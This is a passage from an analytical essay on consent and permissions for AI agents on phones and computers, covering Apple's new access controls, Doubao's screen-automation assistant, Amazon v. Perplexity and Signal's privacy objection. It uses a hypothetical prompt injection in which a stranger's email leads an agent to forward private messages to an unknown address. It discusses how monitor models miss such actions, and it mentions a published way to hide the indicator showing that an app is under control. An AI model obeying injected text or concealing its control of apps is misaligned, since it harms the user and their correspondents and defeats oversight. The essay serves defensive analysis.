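| Limited grant | Only the protected folders the user picks | Only the apps the user picks, with "Ask First" or "At Any Time" for each |
| Full grant | Read, change, delete and export every file | Control the whole Mac, see every window and record every keystroke |
| Steps for a full grant | Three confirmations and a password | Five confirmations and a password |

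Apple's page now lists disk cleaners, file indexers and security software, as well as backup apps, as software that might ask for Full Disk Access, which is a change from its October description. The page also supports Heer's (2026) account of three confirmations in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*. The new dialog defaults to choosing folders.

Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that the changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that already had full access would keep it unless the user removed it. Developers of backup and assistive apps can apply to keep the earlier, simpler process for new users.

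### What the new Mac controls protect

These controls follow several of Android's principles. Users can grant access to specific folders or apps instead of everything, and can withdraw it in the same settings. The warnings describe concrete consequences. The long series of confirmations shouldn't cause much fatigue, because a user sees it once per app.

Developers disagree about the rest of the design. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, called it very considered and said it gives users more control. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, points out that an app can't tell the system which folders it needs or find out which ones it got. That leaves the user with the difficult job of choosing folders by hand from the developer's instructions, and Apple advises anyone who is unsure to contact the developer. Tsai also wants a read-only option. Without one, an agent that only needs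 to read receipts can also delete them.

People began complaining about interruptions within a day. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, objected that people had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work unattended, but Apple had added more. macOS also shows an indicator in the menu bar while one app controls another through the override. Early testers found the indicator annoying, and *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) links to a published method for hiding it.

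For the hotel task, the user would let the agent control Mail and Messages. With "At Any Time", the agent could forward the private messages without asking. With "Ask First", macOS would ask before the agent controlled Mail, and the user would agree because the task requires it. Either way, the user approves control of an app, and the stranger's email can still influence what the agent does inside it. The new settings would do more to prevent a case like Aten's, because a user could give an agent access to a folder of work files but not the message database.

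### Keeping confirmations for rare, irreversible acts

People who defend confirmations can accept that constant prompts fail and still want occasional ones. If a phone asks for a fingerprint only twice a week, always before a serious action, its owner has a reason to read the screen. Controls such as Prudentia's labels and Progent's task policies can help keep approvals rare.

This reply works well for closing an account, changing a password or sending a large payment. These acts are uncommon, the screen can describe them in one line, and the user usually knows whether they wanted them.

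Messages are more difficult because an assistant may send dozens a day, and the recipient can read one before the sender has time to take it back. Asking the user about every message would make the prompts routine again, while asking about none would let the stranger get the private mail. The phone could ask only about recipients the user has never written to, which would catch the hotel attack, although an agent that handles party invitations would still trigger frequent prompts. The phone could also hold outgoing messages for a few minutes so the user can cancel them, but this helps only if the user looks in time.

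### Letting a second model check

A model could check every message without getting tired. Chrome's second model and Anthropic's auto mode both work this way. Given the user's request to text a hotel address to Anna, such a model should easily recognise that forwarding private mail to an unknown address isn't part of the task.

In Anthropic's own test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, a rate low enough that few users would mind. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Auto mode is useful as an extra check, but it would be a poor choice as the only protection for someone's bank account.

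A system can also send the actions the model flags to the user instead of blocking them. Let *m* be the share of harmful actions the model misses, and *b* the share of flagged harmful actions that the user then approves:

> harm that gets through = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

If *m* is 17 percent and users approve half of the flagged actions, about 59 percent of the harm gets through. Blocking all flagged actions would let through only 17 percent, but the user could not correct the model's mistakes. The value of the combination therefore depends on whether people take rare warnings seriously, as does the case for rare confirmations.

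A second model can't consent on a user's behalf either. It predicts what the user would say, and users differ. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators sometimes agreed on what an action would do but disagreed on whether its impact was moderate or significant. A model given its user's past choices might predict well, but false content can mislead it just as it can mislead the user. If the model is given only the request and the proposed text, it can't detect that 14 Harbour Road is the wrong address.

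For now, it seems sensible to require a trusted confirmation for a short list of serious actions, have a model check frequent ones, and block actions outright when a fixed rule can identify the harm.

### A trial that would measure bad approvals

Researchers could compare these options by giving volunteers a phone agent for a month and assigning each person at random to one of four versions:

- The phone asks before every action that affects anyone or anything outside it.
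- The phone asks only before irreversible acts, with a fingerprint on a protected screen.
- A second model blocks whatever it judges the user wouldn't want.
- A second model flags such actions and the user decides.

During the month, the agent would occasionally propose something harmful, such as sending private messages to an unknown address. The researchers would control the receiving accounts and replace the private content before anything left the phone. Participants would agree beforehand to staged errors, without knowing when they would occur. The errors would have to be rare, because people who see one every day will start looking for them.

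The main result would be the share of staged harmful actions that went through in each version. The researchers would also count interruptions and failed legitimate tasks, and compare the first week with the last to see whether attention declined. Some of the staged actions should contain a wrong address or amount, since those errors are the hardest for both people and models to catch. To reliably tell a version that lets through 10 percent from one that lets through 20 percent, the study would need about 200 staged actions per version. At two per person, that means about 100 people in each group, or somewhat more because one person's two answers are likely to be similar.

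Phone makers could rely on fingerprint confirmations for irreversible acts if the confirmations stopped nearly all the staged ones and still worked in the fourth week. If people approved most of the harmful requests even when prompts were rare, a confirmation would mainly show who pressed the button, and protection would have to come from blocking those requests.

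## Who may refuse an agent the user has authorised?

Suppose the user has read every warning and still wants the agent to work in the mailbox. The mail provider may object anyway. Android's consent rule gives developers a veto, but they can use it against agents only if their apps can recognise one. Let D(*a*, *x*) be the developer's answer when *x* attempts action *a*:

> if the app can't tell the agent from the user, D(*a*, agent) = D(*a*, user)

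When an agent acts with its user's authority, an app that lets the user forward mail also lets the agent forward it, even if the developer would have refused. Chinese app makers have tried to regain the power to refuse agents through security checks, and Amazon has tried to do so in court.

### The Doubao phone

In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Doubao Phone Assistant on the Nubia M153, a phone that ZTE sold to developers and industry professionals. When a user asked for a meal or a ride, the assistant worked through the apps by reading the screen and tapping. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that the phone gave the assistant INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that manufacturers normally keep for their own system components. This permission let the assistant tap in other companies' apps without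 those companies' cooperation.

Within days, WeChat warned people who ran it through the assistant about an abnormal login environment and logged them out. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users of their apps to turn the assistant off before continuing. WeChat denied any deliberate action and suggested that the assistant had triggered its existing security checks. Sacks (2026) writes in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked the assistant. She adds that banks had a particular problem because they couldn't tell the agent's actions from the customer's.

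ByteDance replied that the assistant used the permission only with the user's explicit consent and would not make payments or pass identity checks for anyone. On December 5 it also announced limits on the assistant in financial apps, some games and apps that pay people for activity, according to DoNews' *Doubao Phone Assistant* page. By July 2026 ByteDance had apparently stopped trying to operate the biggest apps through the screen. Gao (2026), in *New Doubao Phone Stocks Up by the Hundreds of Thousands*, reported that the next phone model would connect to those apps only if they offered tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside services.

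### Thirty days to object

ByteDance released the consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant on September 14, 2026, with a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). Under SAEP, a developer can refuse the assistant altogether or forbid only some operations, such as taking screenshots, entering text or changing content. For the first 30 days, the assistant would operate only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's apps and apps whose developers had agreed, according to Phoenix Tech's *Doubao Phone Assistant Launches GUI Cooperation Protocol* (2026). After that, ByteDance would treat a developer's silence as permission and extend the assistant to the remaining apps in stages, though a developer could still refuse later.

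This restraint inconvenienced early customers. *The Doubao Phone Hits the Brakes First* (Yan, 2026) describes M153 owners who found after September 14 that the assistant could no longer order their rides and takeaways. Several said they were no longer used to ordering by hand.

The 30 days ended on October 14, and ByteDance published a list of the apps that had refused. Counts from that week range from 151 to 155. GeekPark's *The First AI Phone, Rejected by Half the Internet* (2026) attributes 66 of the apps to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to the short-video company Kuaishou and 11 to the delivery company Meituan. WeChat, Taobao and Alipay refused, as did the three national telecom operators, two large banks and the rival AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi. People can still use all these apps by hand. ByteDance updates the list every Wednesday and promises to act on a new refusal within three working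 days, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026).

The list does not include reasons. In *151 Apps Refuse to Connect to Doubao Phone Assistant*, Lü (2026) suggests some likely ones. Social apps hold private conversations, shops have to know who is responsible for a mistaken order, and competitive games have to keep out cheating software.

### Who enforces a refusal

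*The Doubao Phone Gives Everyone a 30-Day Cooling-Off Period* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, criticises the new rule, comparing it to a neighbour who walks in if the door is unlocked. The assistant still holds the INJECT_EVENTS permission, so the refusal list depends on ByteDance choosing to respect it. The commentary also mentions a new security standard for agents in Chinese finance, which ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, helped write. The standard forbids an agent to read or operate a financial app's screens without the institution's authorisation, whereas SAEP allows this unless the institution refuses.

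This criticism of SAEP is mostly fair. Android's own rule is to block an action when a party hasn't agreed, and a small developer who has never heard of SAEP hasn't agreed to anything. But the commentary's claim that apps have no technical defense goes too far. Zou and colleagues found that an app can stop Doubao from capturing a window by marking it as secure. An app can also refuse to run on the phone.

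Blocking a whole phone is a crude way to refuse an agent, and Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* may have done this. From September 24, the game warned owners of the new NaviX Ultra phone about their device and logged them out. ByteDance said its assistant had done nothing in the game, and GeekPark reports that journalists got the same result with screen automation turned off. Nobody has confirmed the cause, but if the game was reacting to the phone's capabilities, Tencent was turning away people who had never asked an agent to play for them.

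WeChat has a better arrangement with the phone maker Honor. Gao describes how it works:

1. Honor's assistant interprets the user's request and passes it to WeChat.
2. WeChat sends the message or starts the call itself.
3. WeChat reports the result to the assistant, which never gets to read WeChat's screen.

WeChat can still refuse here because it receives a request from a known assistant for a known operation, much as an app does with declared actions.

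### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). A browser identifies itself with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

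Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both prohibit unauthorised access to computers. Everyone agreed that Amazon's customers could visit their own accounts, so the dispute was over whether their permission was enough to authorise the assistant's access.

On March 9, 2026, a federal district court in California found that Perplexity's use of AI agents to access Amazon's site was probably unauthorised because Amazon had refused it, even though customers had permitted it, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the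 data it had obtained there, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit later suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to such agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges examined how the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". They therefore held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

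Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. It had already sent the case back to the district court, so Amazon can continue its suit without the injunction.

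### A customer's permission against a site's refusal

The two courts in effect applied different consent rules. The district court required two agreements:

> lawful only if the customer agrees AND Amazon agrees to the agent

The appeals court found that the agent was a tool the customer was using, not a separate party that Amazon could refuse. Amazon already allowed the customer access, so the court didn't weigh the customer's permission against Amazon's refusal.

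The judges limited their ruling to the facts of the case and set no general rule about agents or about liability under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network. An agent that logged in from its maker's own servers while the customer slept might count as a visitor separate from the customer. The judges also read the CFAA narrowly because it is a criminal law, as the Chinese legal scholar Liang Chenying explains in Ning (2026), *Will Apps Shut Your AI Assistant Out?*. A claim for breach of contract would raise different questions.

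The ruling doesn't force Amazon to serve the assistant either. The court lifted an order against Perplexity, but Amazon can still try to detect and block the assistant's visits. This is harder if the assistant doesn't identify itself.

### Signal's objection

Both disputes are between companies competing for the same customer. Neither involves the people who send that customer messages, which an agent may also read.

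Signal is a messaging app designed to encrypt messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, is among the best-known critics of agents that work across a whole phone. Sacks reports that she warned at the 2025 SXSW conference that these agents threaten to "break the blood-brain barrier between the application layer and the OS layer". Whittaker objects that such an agent connects services that used to be separate and mixes their data.

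Signal's promise that only the people in a conversation can read it depends on the sandbox keeping apps separate. Signal has to decrypt a message to display it, and the sandbox stops other apps from reading the decrypted text. An agent that reads the screen gets that text anyway. If the agent's model runs in a data centre, the message reaches a company that neither person was writing to, even though the encryption worked. Signal can't prevent this by improving its encryption, and a mail or health app that makes a similar promise has the same problem.

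Doubao's assistant uploads an image of the screen for each step of a task, according to Sacks. ByteDance says it doesn't store screen content in the cloud or train models on it. The user can read that assurance before deciding whether to use the assistant, but a friend whose message is on the screen has no say and probably doesn't know. Sacks also quotes Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University, who writes that people seeking convenience unconsciously give one system-level agent information that was once scattered across apps.

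A friend never had full control over who reads their messages, since recipients can show them to others and some have human assistants who read all their mail. But recipients usually choose which messages to show. An agent can read whatever is on the screen during a task, from every contact, and one company can run the same agent for millions of people. The objection is therefore serious for agents that send screens to a server and keep what they learn. It is weaker for an agent whose model runs on the phone and discards the text after the task. Sacks mentions proposals in China to require local processing for chats and photo albums, which would meet much of the objection but wouldn't stop an agent from forwarding the friend's messages after a prompt injection.

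At present, a friend who messages the phone's owner is often best protected when the app blocks the agent. When WeChat blocks Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, it stops Doubao from reading messages from anyone who writes to the owner. This is a good reason to keep the developer's veto, even though the developer may be using it for other reasons.

### Choosing an agent as one chooses a browser

Perplexity replied to Amazon that people have a right to use the AI tools they choose. A website doesn't get to pick its visitors' browsers, and a blind customer doesn't need a shop's permission to use a screen reader. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in the case that the customer, not Perplexity, operates the assistant. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

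Several Chinese legal scholars oppose "dual authorisation", the idea that an agent needs permission from both the user and the app. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University told Yan that an agent assists its user or carries out the user's instructions, so the legal effects of its actions belong to the user. Ning reports a similar argument from Qu Ran of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. She argues that a consumer's right to choose covers comparing and selecting as well as the final purchase, and that a shop shouldn't be able to take away someone's help with this on the grounds that the helper is an AI.

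Speakers at the seminar Ning describes broadly agreed that everyday errands shouldn't need a second authorisation but that payments might. They disagreed about exactly which actions should require one. One speaker proposed an exception for "major" personal and property interests, but Li Shigang, also of Fudan, objected that people would disagree about what counts as major and that a vague exception would make transactions less certain.

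The comparison with browsers is at its most useful in Mark Nottingham's *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* (2026), which explains why people can trust a browser to represent them. Nottingham, who works on web standards, gives these reasons:

- A browser gives a website some abilities without giving it access to the whole computer.
- It also protects the website's interests, for example by displaying pages predictably.
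- Standards bodies negotiate the balance between users and sites in the open.
- People can switch to another browser, so its maker has a reason to serve them well.
- Everyone gets the same terms. If people had to bargain with each site separately they would give up, as they do with cookie banners.

AI agents don't have an agreed role of this kind. Nottingham points out that users have little assurance that an agent works for them, and that a website can't know whether an agent will discard the site's data after the task or republish it. He doesn't think isolating agents fixes this. "Sandboxing isn't bargaining", he writes, because agents can still ask for intrusive permissions until people give in. He would limit the tools an agent can call and have those limits become the norm, so that users and services know what to expect.

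Nottingham's essay therefore supports the right to choose an agent only conditionally. Firefox and Chrome follow much the same public rules, but a user who picks an agent accepts whatever its maker has decided, and so does everyone whose data the agent reads. Comet, for example, does not identify itself to sites. Browsers normally do, and an agent should arguably do the same if it is to be treated like a browser. Perplexity could reply that Amazon had already promised to block it. If a site may turn away any agent that identifies itself, those agents will lose customers to agents that don't.

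### Companies that refuse rivals and admit themselves

Many of the companies that refused Doubao are building their own agents. Gao reports that Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to Taobao, Alipay and its travel and map apps early in 2026, and that WeChat began testing an assistant called Xiaowei in June. Likewise, SAEP opened ByteDance's own apps to Doubao from the first day.

Gao concludes that the dispute is mainly about power, not privacy. This fits GeekPark's finding that companies which depend on people spending time in their apps mostly refused, while those that care more about completing a sale mostly didn't. No app of the online retailer JD was on the October list, although JD handles payments and addresses just as Taobao does. The pattern is suggestive, but JD's absence from the list doesn't prove that it considers the assistant safe. Companies can also have both security and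 commercial motives. A bank that can't tell its customers from software has a real security problem, even if it also has commercial reasons to refuse ByteDance.

The agent's maker can also abuse its position, for example by having the agent send shoppers to the maker's own store. Sacks reports a proposal to treat agents as gatekeepers under competition law, so that ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, could not steer buyers to the shopping service on Douyin, the company's Chinese version of TikTok.

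The owner of an operating system has more power to refuse an agent than any single app does. Google lets only preinstalled assistants operate apps in a separate window, and Apple names only parts of its own system as callers of App Intents. ByteDance got screen access through a deal with ZTE that a small company probably couldn't get. When an operating-system owner keeps other agents out for security while its own agent reads mail and places orders, it makes the phone safer and also protects its own business.

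The European Union addresses this problem through the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts extra duties on very large platforms. According to Mei Zhen, a company lawyer whom Ning quotes, if such a platform lets its own AI assistant into its ecosystem, it must give other companies' AI tools equal access to the same hardware and software, free of charge and with proper documentation. Mei also cites an interim order in which the European Commission told Meta to let other companies' assistants back into WhatsApp, after Meta had admitted only Meta AI. WhatsApp is a single app, so that order doesn't settle what Google or Apple must allow on a whole phone.

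Equal access would be a large change on a phone, because a user could install a rival assistant and give it the same functions and screen automation as Gemini. The security argument against this is strong, because malware has abused accessibility services and every additional agent with such access gives attackers another program to manipulate.

But an attacker can also mislead the platform's own agent, as Google acknowledges in its warnings about Gemini. A platform could meet the security concern by setting conditions for every agent, including its own, such as resisting a fixed set of attacks and asking for confirmation before each payment. If Gemini passed and a rival failed, Google would have a good reason to refuse the rival. A rule that admits an agent because of who made it is much harder to defend on security grounds.

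China has no equivalent of the DMA. Zhai Wei, a competition-law scholar quoted by Ning, thinks a dominant platform that refuses agents without good reason could be breaking Chinese antitrust law. Jiang Guoqiang, a lawyer at the same seminar, pointed out that proving dominance is difficult there and recommended the European approach of imposing duties directly on important platforms.

### What each rule means for the friend and the mail provider

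In the hotel example, the friend has probably written some of the private messages in the user's mailbox. The possible rules treat the friend and the mail provider differently:

| Rule | Mail provider | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| An app or site may refuse any agent | Can keep the agent out, including to promote its own | Protected from outside agents if the provider refuses them |
| The user's permission is enough | Has to treat the agent as the user | Depends on which agent the user picked |
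| A refusal must apply equally to the provider's own agent | Can forbid all agents to forward mail, but not only its rivals' | More companies may read the messages, all within the same limits |
| Agents follow a public standard, as browsers do | Can recognise the agent and knows roughly how it will behave | The standard could forbid agents to keep other people's messages |

If the provider refuses the agent, the stranger's email does no harm, because the agent never reads it. But the user then has to look up the hotel by hand or use the provider's own assistant, which may be just as easy to fool.

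If the user's permission is enough, the agent finds the booking, and the provider has no legal grounds to object when the agent reads the rest of the mailbox. The provider can still run fraud checks, but the messages forwarded to the stranger look like ordinary mail from a customer in good standing. The friend would have no claim against the provider for giving the agent access, and might never learn that the stranger had the messages.

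Under equal treatment, the provider could, for example, let every agent search mail but require the user to confirm anything an agent forwards. This rule would protect the friend better than either of the simpler ones, provided the user read the confirmation. Agents would also have to identify themselves, because a provider can't apply a rule for agents to software that passes as the user.

Texting the friend is the easier half of the task. Under an arrangement like the one between Honor and WeChat, the agent would give the messaging app the address and the friend's name, and the app would send the text. The agent wouldn't need to read any messages in their chat. The same solution doesn't work for the mailbox, because the agent has to read mail to find the booking, and some of that mail may be from the friend.
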